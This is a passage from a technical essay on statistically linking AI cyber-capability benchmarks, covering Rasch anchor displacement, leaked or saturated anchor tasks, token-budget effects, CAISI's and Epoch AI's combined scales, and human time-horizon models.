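Here $O$ is the log odds of the observed success rate, $E_0$ is the log odds expected at the anchor's fixed difficulty, and $E_1$ is the log odds expected if the anchor were one logit harder. Suppose systems whose ability equals the anchor's fixed difficulty make 60 attempts at it. They should succeed 30 times, so $E_0=0$. If the anchor were one logit harder, they should succeed about 16 times, so $E_1=-1$. If they actually succeed 53 times, $O$ is 2.0 and the displacement is −2.0, which means the anchor is two logits easier than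 its fixed difficulty.

A leaked anchor can make sound ones look suspicious. In the example, the five differences from the mean shift of 1.4 are −0.3, −0.5, −0.5, −0.3 and +1.6, so the four sound anchors seem to have become harder although they have not changed. *Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations* describes this as an artefact of displacements that must add up to zero.

There is no agreed cut-off for a large displacement. *Different Methods of Adjusting for Form Difficulty Under the Rasch Model* compares four approaches, one of which uses a 0.3-logit rule. The Winsteps manual page *Displacement measures* says that random displacements below 0.5 logits are unlikely to matter much, and quotes a 1976 finding that supports this for tests of more than 20 questions. O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues end *How much item drift is too much?* by asking readers which thresholds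 they use and why.

Applying the 0.3-logit rule to all the anchors at once would leave the example with no usable anchors. It is safer to remove the worst anchor and recalculate before judging the rest. Without the leaked anchor, the mean returns to 1.0 and every remaining difference is within 0.1 of it. The manual also gives a rule of thumb that removing an anchor changes the measured abilities by about its displacement divided by the number of anchors left, which here is 1.6 divided by 4, or 0.4 logits.

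Fixed cut-offs also don't account for how precisely the evaluator measured each anchor. If each difficulty has a standard error of 0.26, as in the earlier example, the gap between one anchor's difference and the average of four others has a standard error of 0.41. The leaked anchor is two logits, or 4.9 standard errors, from the average of the other four, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But an unchanged anchor would be more than 0.5 logits away about 22% of the time, so a 0.5-logit rule would often discard good tasks.

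Tolerating small displacements is also justified only if they are random. If newer models have seen partial hints for ten anchors, making each anchor 0.4 logits easier, all ten pass the 0.5-logit rule and the whole shift is wrong by 0.4 logits.

### Removing anchors one round at a time

*From Displacement to Stability* (Coniam, Lee and Lampropoulou, 2025) describes how a language-testing company removed anchors in rounds until the scale stabilised. The company started with 76 anchors for a reading test and 36 for a listening test. In each round, it removed every anchor displaced by more than 0.5 logits, estimated the scale again and checked the remaining anchors. After four rounds, 27 reading anchors and 10 listening anchors were left. The original anchor values came from expert judgement, so many of the removals may reflect poor initial estimates rather than drift. Still, a cyber evaluator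 who started with eight anchors and lost a similar proportion would have only two or three left.

Automatic removal can also do harm when the groups of test takers differ. *A Cautionary Tale about Item Equating with Fluctuating Samples* describes a psychometrician who overlooked a change in the mix of examinees, mistook its effect for drift and removed many sound anchors. The scale jumped, and scores could no longer be compared between administrations. A cyber evaluator could make the same mistake if the newer group contained more systems that were unusually good at web security. All the web anchors would look easier, even though none had leaked. When the anchors that seem to have shifted all come from one category, the evaluator should check for this kind of *differential task functioning* before removing any.

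Robust methods reduce the influence of outliers without requiring anyone to choose sound anchors in advance. The simplest is the median, whose standard error with five sound anchors is about 20% larger than the mean's, a modest loss of precision for protection against one bad anchor. A *robust z* statistic divides each anchor's distance from the median by 0.74 times the interquartile range. It is about 13 for the leaked anchor, but this exaggerates the evidence because the four sound anchors happen to agree so closely. For the two-parameter model, *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* (2022) proposes an estimator that ignores sufficiently extreme items and flags changed ones at a chosen false-alarm rate.

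All these methods need most of the anchors to be sound. If three of five anchors had leaked and each had a difference of 3.0, the median difference would be 3.0 and the two sound anchors would look like outliers. *Robust-mean-geometric-mean and Robust Haberman linking with invariant item discriminations* (Robitzsch, 2026) likewise deals with *sparse* differential functioning, where only a few items behave differently.

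An evaluator can test a rule for removing anchor tasks by linking a test to itself. *Finding Stability* (2022), from the US testing company ACT, does this with an exam that ACT gave at two different times. A perfect link would convert every score to itself, so any deviation is an error. To do the same for a cyber benchmark, an evaluator could give the same unchanged tasks to two groups of systems under the same conditions.

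Some defective tasks can be detected from a single round of testing. Stronger systems should succeed more often on a valid task, so success on it should correlate positively with total score. Truong and colleagues used this correlation and related statistics to flag questions in nine benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics and medicine. On inspection, up to 84% of the flagged questions had evident flaws. They warn that a task can also correlate negatively with total score because it depends on a different skill. With only a dozen cyber systems, chance is another likely cause, so flagged tasks should be reviewed rather than automatically removed.

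### Leaks that affect every anchor

If all four original anchors leak and each becomes two logits easier for the newer systems, their differences are 3.1, 2.9, 2.9 and 3.1. The mean is 3.0, and the anchors agree as closely as before. The differences would be the same without any leak if the newer systems were two logits stronger than previously thought. Neither displacement statistics nor the median can detect this leak, so the evaluator needs evidence from outside the anchor set.

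One check is to ask a system for the answer without giving it any means of working it out. Kassianik and colleagues did this with BOTS v1, a public set of 31 defensive questions in which systems search security logs to investigate two simulated incidents. Given only the questions, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the available points, GPT-5.6 Sol 50.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 50.0%, while three other models earned between 13% and 18%. With the logs and tools, all six earned between 81% and 94%, so this difference was hard to see in the normal scores. The researchers consider the results consistent with contamination, but they don't establish how the models came to know the answers.

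The same test should work well for capture-the-flag puzzles, since a system is very unlikely to guess a flag. If a system gives the correct flag without opening the puzzle, that is strong evidence of a leak. Failing to give the flag is much weaker evidence that the puzzle hasn't leaked, because the system may have memorized the method but not the flag. For the same reason, replacing a published puzzle's flag solves only part of the problem.

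Evaluators can also write a *twin* for each anchor, a new private task that requires the same skills and a similar amount of work. Suppose preserved older systems solve both an anchor and its twin 40% of the time, while newer systems solve the anchor 90% of the time and the twin 60%. The anchor is then 1.8 logits easier than its twin for the newer systems and equally hard for the older ones, so the estimated effect of the leak is 1.8 logits. If the twin were somewhat harder than the original anchor, that difference would appear in both groups and cancel out when one gap is subtracted from the other.

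Each of the four success rates comes from 60 attempts, so the 95% interval for this estimate runs from about 0.6 to 3.0 logits. One pair is therefore enough to detect only a large leak. Using ten pairs would cut the standard error from 0.63 to 0.20, not accounting for systems that are unusually good or bad at particular tasks.

A new private benchmark on the same subject gives similar but weaker evidence. Z.ai placed its model GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found that it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own uncontaminated software-engineering benchmark. Leaks from the public benchmarks could explain the discrepancy, but so could a different mix of tasks.

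Another check is to compare puzzles from before and after a model's training cut-off, the date when its training data end. A model might solve 70% of the earlier puzzles and 50% of the later ones, a gap of 0.85 logits. The later puzzles may be harder, so the comparison also needs an older model whose training ended before either group appeared. If that model solves 40% of the earlier puzzles and 30% of the later ones, the later group is about 0.44 logits harder. The remaining 0.41 logits could come from a leak or from a difference in the two models' skills. Cybench alone can't support this test for recent models because all its puzzles date from 2024 or earlier, so an evaluator would have to add newer puzzles from the same competitions.

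### Saturated anchors

An anchor task that stays private and unchanged can still stop being useful if systems become too good at it. In the Rasch model, an attempt with success probability $P$ provides $P(1-P)$ of information about difficulty or ability. This is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and 0.0099 at 99%, so it takes about 1,500 attempts at 99% to match the precision of 60 attempts at 50%.

When the success rate is close to 100%, tiny changes in it also look like drift. The difference between 99% and 98% is 0.7 logits, which exceeds the 0.5-logit cut-off. But a real leak may go unnoticed because the success rate has almost no room to rise.

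The AI Security Institute (AISI) has reached this limit with its private cyber tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time under the cap, and the sixth every time without the cap.

Perfect scores set only a lower limit on ability. If a system made ten attempts at each of six equally hard tasks and never failed, an evaluator could be 95% confident that its success rate was above 95%. That would put the system at least three logits above the tasks, but the evaluator couldn't tell whether it was four logits above or eight. The six tasks therefore can't show how far Mythos Preview is ahead of GPT-5.5.

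Cybench was a useful source of anchors for only a short time. Most of its tasks were too hard for the systems of 2024, but by November 2025 Anthropic was reporting a success rate of about 82% for Claude Opus 4.5 on its subset of the tasks, according to an update to Peters's study of cyber time horizons. Evaluators therefore have to run new, harder tasks alongside the old ones while several systems still solve some tasks and fail others in both sets.

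### Token budgets

Evaluators can delay saturation by capping the budget, but a task's difficulty then depends partly on the cap. When AISI removed its cap, success rates were too high to calculate time horizons, and the task that had separated GPT-5.5 from Mythos Preview no longer did.

Changing the budget between two administrations is a problem because it helps some systems more than others, as Kassianik and colleagues show. They rescored completed Cybench attempts, counting a success only if the model had spent no more than $0.80 when it solved the task. The table compares those results with the same attempts at their full budget of $2.10, and the last column converts the change to logits.

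| System | $0.80 cap | Full budget | Change (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 0.84 |

If an evaluator used the lower cap on an old set and the higher one on a new set, the new set would look 0.38 logits too easy when linked through GPT-5.5 and 0.84 logits too easy when linked through Opus 4.8. Removing anchors or averaging the systems wouldn't fix this, because the conditions differ for every task.

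Large token budgets also help newer models more than older ones. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests by the institute and the security firm Irregular on models released through November 2025. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Earlier models had often stopped making progress quickly, so a low cap had little effect on their success rates.

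The token budget can have a large effect on a time horizon. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models on 291 offensive cyber tasks and used estimates from ten security professionals to calibrate the human completion times. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) gives its 50% horizon for GPT-5.3 Codex as 3.1 hours. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this figure is for a budget of two million tokens and that the horizon rose to 10.5 hours with ten million. At the doubling time of 5.7 months that Lyptus found for models released since 2024, the increase equals about ten months of progress. An evaluator who tested older models at the lower budget and newer ones at the higher budget could mistake the effect of the budget for an improvement in the models.

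The jump from 3.1 to 10.5 hours may overstate the effect of the budget. An unsigned summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, says the higher figure came from rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex's failures with ten million tokens. If Lyptus reran only the failures, the model had a second attempt at those tasks as well as a larger budget. If a system solves a task half the time whatever its budget, rerunning only the failures raises its measured success rate from 50% to 75%, or by 1.1 logits. Continuing the attempts that ran out of tokens, or rerunning every task, would avoid this bias. The summary also lists no task longer than 6.8 hours, so the 10.5-hour horizon appears to be an extrapolation beyond the tasks.

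The AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps its cap of 2.5 million tokens so that results are comparable. A fixed budget can still reveal substantial progress. AISI reports that, with ten million tokens, the average number of steps completed on its 32-step simulated corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. But AISI acknowledges that its cap understates what models can do. If each generation makes better use of extra tokens, the understatement grows, so a trend measured at a fixed low budget may underestimate the rate of progress.

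The best achievable result matters more for judging what an attacker could do, since an attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens. At AISI's limit of 50 million, the average attempt cost only about $10. However, the best result depends on how much effort the evaluator puts into finding it, and older models may never have received as much. In AISI's published results for the network, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for at most ten million tokens, while several later models ran for up to 100 million.

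The fixed budget is better for calculating a link, because anchors and shared systems need matching conditions. A claim about risk should use the highest budget tested and state what it was. Evaluators can get both results from one set of runs if they record how many tokens each system had used when it succeeded. They can then count the successes at any lower cap, as Kassianik and colleagues did, provided the systems didn't adjust their behaviour to a known budget. Old runs that stopped at two million tokens can't show what would have happened at ten million, so it is worth running a few preserved systems at the higher budget before they become unavailable.

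## How CAISI combines four cyber benchmarks on one scale

CAISI's cyber scale is the clearest official example of linking benchmarks through the AI systems they have in common. In July 2026, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, by fitting a Rasch (1PL) model to AI systems' results on four benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

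CAISI's cyber scale combines four benchmarks: ExploitBench, the puzzle set CTF-Archive-Diamond, and the older Cybench and CVE-Bench. CVE-Bench has 40 web applications with known vulnerabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). CAISI fits the cyber scale separately from its general scale, which covers mathematics, science and software engineering, so a model's mathematics results don't affect its cyber score.

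### Budgets and points

CAISI says it controlled agent software and token budgets across its benchmarks to make results comparable. For the puzzles, it used the standard agent in Inspect, an open-source testing program, and allowed one million weighted tokens. The weighted total is all output tokens plus 23% of unique input tokens and 2% of total input tokens, which include everything the model rereads. A run with 400,000 output tokens, one million unique input tokens and 18.5 million total input tokens would use the whole budget. For ExploitBench, which had a message limit instead, the agent closely matched the benchmark's public version.

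CAISI reports ability in points, with 400 points for a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task. Chess ratings use the same unit. Since a tenfold change in odds is $\ln 10 = 2.303$ logits,

$$\text{points} = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\theta + \text{constant} \approx 174\,\theta + \text{constant}.$$

The constant is arbitrary, so only differences between systems have a meaning. A gap of $g$ points multiplies the odds by $10^{g/400}$.

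The GLM-5.2 assessment shows cyber abilities only on a chart, but CAISI's May evaluation of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) lists some scores from the general scale. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999. The 261-point gap equals 1.5 logits, so GPT-5.5 has about 4.5 times the odds of success on any task. It should solve 82% of the tasks that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, and 33% of those that Opus 4.6 solves 10% of the time. CAISI's 95% margins are 28 and 27 points, respectively. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for the odds ratio is about 3.6 to 5.6.

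### What connects the benchmarks

The four benchmarks can share a scale because CAISI ran some systems on more than one of them. CAISI published results for seven systems on the two older benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench, in its December 2025 evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. The last column of the table below is the logit of the CVE-Bench score minus the logit of the Cybench score.

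| System | CVE-Bench | Cybench | CVE-Bench easier by (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 73.5% | −0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7% | 46.9% | 0.82 |
| gpt-oss | 42.2% | 49.5% | −0.29 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% | 40.0% | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7% | 40.0% | −0.14 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0% | 35.5% | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 0.60 |

The average is 0.15 logits, or 26 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.6, so the two benchmarks were about equally hard for this group. The links from Opus 4 and GPT-5 differ by 1.2 logits, but chance could explain much of the spread if each system attempted each benchmark's roughly 40 tasks only once. Three of the seven systems also come from DeepSeek, so the interval may be too narrow.

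Four systems have full results on both newer benchmarks: Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. None of them appears in the December table, and no system in that table appears in the tables of the DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 evaluations. The published results therefore don't link the older benchmarks to the newer ones. CAISI presumably has other results that do, since its general scale uses 35 models and the tables list only a few. But it doesn't say which systems, or how many, took both an old and a new cyber benchmark. CAISI's trend line and any comparison of a 2025 system with a 2026 one depend on that overlap.

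CAISI doesn't publish fit statistics either. It says the 1PL model has strong predictive performance but gives no figure, such as its accuracy on results left out of the fit. The average prediction error for each system on each benchmark would also help. If GPT-5.5 did better than predicted on most puzzles and worse on most ExploitBench tasks, a single ability score would not be enough to describe it.

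In May, CAISI said it planned to publish a fuller account of the method soon, but none seems to have appeared by late November. The July assessment repeats the basic formula, and the assessment of Kimi K3 later that month refers readers to earlier reports. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe related statistical models that estimate question difficulty, but NIST, CAISI's parent institute, published their paper in February, before CAISI announced this plan.

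CAISI also appears to have stopped publishing new results. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that Congress began asking in August why the centre no longer released its assessments. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still issues some other work, but neither the draft guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) nor the chemistry benchmark reported in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* updates the cyber scale.

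### ExploitBench's partial scores

A 1PL model requires each task to be scored as a success or failure, but ExploitBench awards up to 16 flags for each of its 41 vulnerabilities. CAISI doesn't explain how it reconciles the two, and there are at least three ways to do so.

CAISI could treat every ExploitBench flag as a separate task, which would give 656 tasks whose results are far from independent. It could count an attempt as a success only if it reaches a chosen milestone. Or it could count each attempt as a fractional success, so that capturing 4 of 16 flags enters the fit as 0.25. The software accepts fractions, but this method treats a system that always captures a quarter of the flags the same as one that captures all of them in a quarter of its attempts. CAISI writes that it fits the model to "question/task scores", which is compatible with fractions, and it counts ExploitBench as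 41 tasks rather than 656, but these details don't establish which method it used.

The choice could matter a great deal for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) scores it at 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview in the GLM-5.2 assessment. If fractions count and all tasks are equally hard, Kimi K3 is 1.04 logits, or about 180 points, behind Mythos Preview. But Kimi K3 did not reach arbitrary code execution, the highest milestone, on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, whereas the strongest models reached it on 20 on average. If only that milestone counted, Kimi K3 would have no finite ability estimate. An evaluator who saw no successes in 41 attempts could still be 95% confident that the model's success rate was below about 7%, which would put it at least 2.5 logits, or roughly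 440 points, behind a model that succeeds 20 times.

### Kimi K3, placed from one benchmark

UK AISI and CAISI could run only some tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. They placed it on the cyber scale using ExploitBench alone and gave it a wider confidence interval than the other models. This placement assumes that Kimi K3's skill at exploit development is a fair guide to its ability on the other benchmarks.

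GPT-5.5's results show how misleading that assumption can be. The model leads Opus 4.8 by 0.11 logits (19 points) on ExploitBench but by 0.94 logits (162 points) on the puzzles. An evaluator with only the ExploitBench results would conclude that the two models were nearly equal. Two models can even change order from one benchmark to another, as GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview seem to do. A standard 1PL fit widens a model's interval when the model has attempted fewer tasks, but not to allow for the possibility that it has an unusual balance of skills, so Kimi K3's interval may still be too narrow.

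The ExploitBench score also depends on the run. UK AISI and CAISI score GLM-5.2 at 24% but don't explain why this differs from the 21.4% (standard error 0.9 points) in the July assessment. On CAISI's scale, Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is about 70 points with the higher score and 95 with the lower one.

Results from a simulated corporate network, which isn't one of the four benchmarks on the scale, are separate evidence for the same order. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 and well behind the strongest US models at step 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. These results don't confirm the size of either gap on the scale.

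### DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a partly predicted score

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI ran only some of the 285 puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond and used item response theory to estimate the score on the full set, 32%. The usual procedure is:

1. Estimate the system's ability from the puzzles it attempted.
2. Use that ability to predict its chance of solving each remaining puzzle, whose difficulty is known from other systems' results.
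3. Add the expected successes to the actual ones.

Suppose 135 of the puzzles have a difficulty of 0 and 150 have a difficulty of 2. A system attempts 60 of the easier ones and solves 30, so its estimated ability is 0. It should solve half of the other 75 easier puzzles and 12% of the harder ones. Together with the 30 it already solved, that makes about 85 out of 285, or 30%. Applying its 50% success rate to the whole set would have greatly overestimated its score.

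This works only if the difficulties estimated from other systems also hold for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the system in the example were one logit weaker on the harder puzzles than its ability suggests, its true score would be 26%. Leaving out puzzles at random or by their known difficulty doesn't bias the estimate. But the estimate would be too high if runs tended to crash or go missing on puzzles where the model was doing poorly.

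CAISI doesn't publish the number of puzzles attempted or a margin of error for the 32%. It also doesn't say whether it used only puzzle results to estimate the ability behind the prediction. The general statistical model in the May evaluation covered five subjects, so if CAISI used that model, DeepSeek V4 Pro's mathematics and science results would have influenced its puzzle score. The predicted successes contain no new information, so feeding them back into the fit as real results would make DeepSeek's ability look more precisely measured than it is.

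The comparison between Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro depends most on how the benchmarks are linked. CAISI has no ExploitBench result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Kimi K3's position comes only from ExploitBench. The two models happen to have the same score, 32%, on different benchmarks. If all tasks within each benchmark are equally hard and no other results are used, the distance between the models equals the difference in difficulty between the benchmarks. Averaged over the four systems tested on both, that difference is 0.72 logits, which puts Kimi K3 about 126 points ahead. Using only Mythos Preview to link the benchmarks reduces the lead to 62 points, and using only GPT-5.5 raises it to 217. More runs of either model on the same benchmark would not narrow that range, but running DeepSeek V4 Pro on ExploitBench would allow a direct comparison.

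### The case for one parameter per task

CAISI's choice not to use a two-parameter model is reasonable for the amount of data it has. The four benchmarks have about 400 tasks in their published versions, and a two-parameter model would have to estimate a discrimination as well as a difficulty for each task, using results from probably a few dozen systems at most. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* estimates both for more than 5,000 questions, but it has results from 192 language models.

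Fixing the suite in advance is another strength. CAISI says it didn't choose benchmarks based on results, and its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation shows why this matters. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself reported, the model looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's suite, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek may have selected benchmarks that favoured its model, or the two suites may emphasise different skills. Either way, choosing the suite afterwards could have moved the result by six months.

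The statistical model assumes that every task separates strong systems from weak ones equally sharply, which is the main objection to it. Suppose ExploitBench separates them 30% more sharply than the other benchmarks. A system placed on the scale using only its ExploitBench results would then appear 30% too far from its competitors, and Kimi K3's 180-point gap behind Mythos Preview would really be about 140 points. Systems with results on all four benchmarks would be less affected, because the errors would partly average out.

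A compromise would be to estimate one discrimination for each benchmark, which adds only three parameters. The published scores aren't enough to determine whether this is necessary. In logits, the seven systems in the December table are spread about 22% more widely on Cybench than on CVE-Bench. With so few systems, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two spreads runs from about 0.6 to 2.3, so the true spreads could well be equal. For the newer pair of benchmarks, the spreads differ by 7%, but that comparison includes only four systems.

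On its general scale, CAISI gives each benchmark within a subject equal weight. If it does the same on the cyber scale, one ExploitBench task counts about seven times as much as one puzzle, because there are 41 ExploitBench tasks and 285 puzzles. Equal weights stop the largest benchmark from dominating, but they also make the result depend on how tasks are grouped into benchmarks. Splitting the puzzles into two benchmarks would raise their share of the total weight from a quarter to two fifths, even with no new results.

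### Linking whole-benchmark scores

The research organisation Epoch AI links benchmarks without using results on individual tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model a system's average score on a whole benchmark as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, and $D_b$ and $\alpha_b$ are the difficulty and slope of benchmark $b$. The formula looks like the two-parameter model, but the slope has a different meaning. A benchmark whose tasks range from very easy to very hard has a shallow slope, because its average score rises slowly as systems improve. In the earlier example with half the tasks at −2 and half at +2, one logit of ability raised the logit of the average score by only 0.45. A separate slope for each benchmark can correct for much of this compression.

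Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so fewer than one in five of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a result. They kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, to ensure enough overlap. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an easy language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The method now underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which uses Bayesian modelling to include uncertainty.

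Whole-benchmark scores are much easier to obtain than results on individual tasks, which many organisations never release. But a fit to these scores can't reveal a leaked or broken task, or show that two systems with the same average solved different tasks. Many of the scores come from outside sources that used different agent software for different models. Ho and colleagues warn that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet. They also acknowledge that splitting a benchmark in two would double its weight, and would like to adapt the method to single questions.

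For its cyber version of the index, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks in June 2026. It entered the four difficulty tiers of the UK institute's puzzles as four benchmarks, which may give that suite more weight than a single entry would. Epoch AI treated 65% as the maximum score on ExploitGym, because the ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60% to 70% of the benchmark's 898 vulnerabilities can be fully exploited in the default setting. A system that exploits 292 of the 898 then scores 50% instead of 32.5%, a difference of 0.73 logits. Epoch AI reports that any maximum of 50% or more leads to similar results.

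Epoch AI also found that published scores for Mythos Preview came from two versions of the model, an early checkpoint and the much stronger version that selected companies received in April. It entered them as separate systems. Treating them as one would have made a benchmark run only on the April version look too easy. The same mistake is possible whenever benchmarks are linked through shared systems, because one model name may refer to several versions.

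Epoch AI puts the April version clearly ahead of GPT-5.5, but most of its cyber benchmarks measure exploit development, where Mythos Preview is strongest. A suite with more puzzles could have produced a smaller lead. A better statistical model would not settle which skills to include or in what proportion, because that is a decision about what "cyber ability" should mean.

The approaches agree better on large gaps. CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with a US model released four months earlier. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK institute, using its own cyber tasks and simulated networks, found that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber index and estimated a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. These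 estimates cover different models and dates, so they are only a rough check on CAISI's scale.

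## Using human completion time as the common measure of difficulty

CAISI and Epoch AI can put a benchmark on their scales only if some AI systems have results both on it and on other benchmarks. Using human completion times avoids this requirement. The evaluator uses the time a skilled person would need for each task as the measure of its difficulty, then determines a system's ability from how its success rate falls as the times get longer. METR introduced the method for software tasks in March 2025. Since then, Sean Peters, Lyptus Research and AISI have applied it to offensive cybersecurity.

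### The time-horizon model

If a task takes a person $t$ minutes, the model gives system $m$ a probability of success of

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_m(\log_2 h_m-\log_2 t)}}.$$

The chance of success is one half when $t=h_m$, so $h_m$ is the system's 50% time horizon. The system's log-odds of success fall by $\beta_m$ each time the human time doubles. This is a two-parameter item response model with $\log_2 h_m$ as the ability and $\log_2 t$ as the difficulty, except that the slope varies by system instead of by task. The evaluator also fixes the difficulties before any system runs, so only $h_m$ and $\beta_m$ have to be estimated for each system, which ordinary logistic regression can do.

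Fixing task difficulties from human completion times removes the arbitrary origin and unit that make separate fits incomparable. Adding 1 to every difficulty would mean doubling every human time, but those times are data and can't be rescaled freely. The method works like fixed-parameter calibration in which every task is an anchor. It can also use tasks that no system has solved, such as the 32 Cybench tasks that a Rasch fit couldn't place. Each has a first-solve time, so failing a 20-minute task can count as stronger evidence of low ability than failing a 25-hour one.

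Suppose a system solves 80% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes, 50% of those that take an hour and 20% of those that take four hours. Each step is two doublings and costs 1.39 logits, so $\beta$ is 0.69. The 50% horizon is 60 minutes, and the horizon at any other success rate $p$ is

$$\log_2 t_p = \log_2 h - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At 80%, the last term is 1.39/0.69, or two doublings, so the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. A second system with the same 50% horizon but half the slope would have an 80% horizon of just under 4 minutes, yet it would solve more of the four-hour tasks (33%) than the first. Comparing a 50% horizon from one study with an 80% horizon from another therefore requires knowing the slope.

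The logistic curve is also a modelling choice. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical problems, compares it with exponential decay, in which the success rate halves with every additional $h$ minutes of human time. Both curves gave nearly the same ranking of AI models and similar horizons, but they differ more away from the 50% point. For a system with a 50% horizon of one hour, exponential decay gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with 15 for the logistic curve, and a success rate of 6% on four-hour tasks, compared with 20%.

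### Three cyber studies

Peters (2025) describes *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* as a rough research note, written mainly for his own learning. Peters, a software engineer, paid for the runs himself. He combined 552 tasks from five benchmarks, ranging from terminal commands that take a second to the hardest Cybench puzzle. At least 462 had times of ten minutes or less. He ran nine models released between 2019 and mid-2025, with one attempt per task and a limit of 15 or 25 tool calls on the puzzles. GPT-2 and GPT-3 can only continue a text, so he entered zeros for them on all the puzzles. The best models had a 50% horizon of about 6 minutes.

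Only the Cybench times came from records of people solving the tasks. Peters wrote CyBashBench, a set of very short terminal tasks, and completed some of them by hand and estimated times for the rest. For the other three sets, he estimated some times, asked Claude Opus 4 to estimate others, reviewed its answers and repeated the process. He used Cybench tasks as reference points for the two other puzzle sets, so any bias in Cybench's first-solve times spread to those sets. Every task longer than ten minutes came from Cybench or NYU CTF.

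Peters and Jack Payne later planned an extension that would include real vulnerabilities as well as puzzles, run each task three to five times, and use time estimates from a security professional. Lyptus Research's 2026 study of 291 tasks uses the same five benchmarks and the two that Peters and Payne planned to add, CVE-Bench and CyberGym. In *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, Lyptus advertised for paid professionals to supply time data on tasks that matched their skills. Clark reports that Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon, at 3.2 hours, followed by GPT-5.3 Codex at 3.1. Miller (2026) describes a companion study with Peters and Payne in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Cybersecurity Tasks*, in which people also attempted tasks of increasing length, but he calls the work exploratory.

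AISI uses its private suite of self-contained tasks, which test skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI focuses on the 80% horizon, which it estimates at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under AISI's usual cap of 2.5 million tokens. It calculates error bars by resampling 1,000 times, each time drawing first the tasks and then the runs within them.

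### When the times measure different things

A fast team's solve time, a typical professional's working time and an expert's guess at the time needed are different quantities. Suppose professionals take four times as long as the fastest competition team on every puzzle. A system with a horizon of 60 minutes in professional time will have a horizon of 15 minutes on a benchmark that uses first-solve times. Dividing every $t$ by four subtracts 2 from every difficulty, so the fitted ability also falls by 2. Other methods estimate this shift, $B$, from shared tasks or systems. The time-horizon method links the two benchmarks by assuming that the shift is zero.

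Peters's 6-minute horizon on hacking tasks may be short partly because it is based on first-solve times. METR had found a horizon of about 60 minutes on software tasks, using times from professional developers. When a reader pointed out that first-solve times are the fastest times, not typical ones, Peters agreed that this could explain much of the difference. He also suggests that hacking tasks may be harder for AI systems because one wrong step can ruin an attempt with little feedback. We can't tell from the tenfold gap alone how much each explanation contributes.

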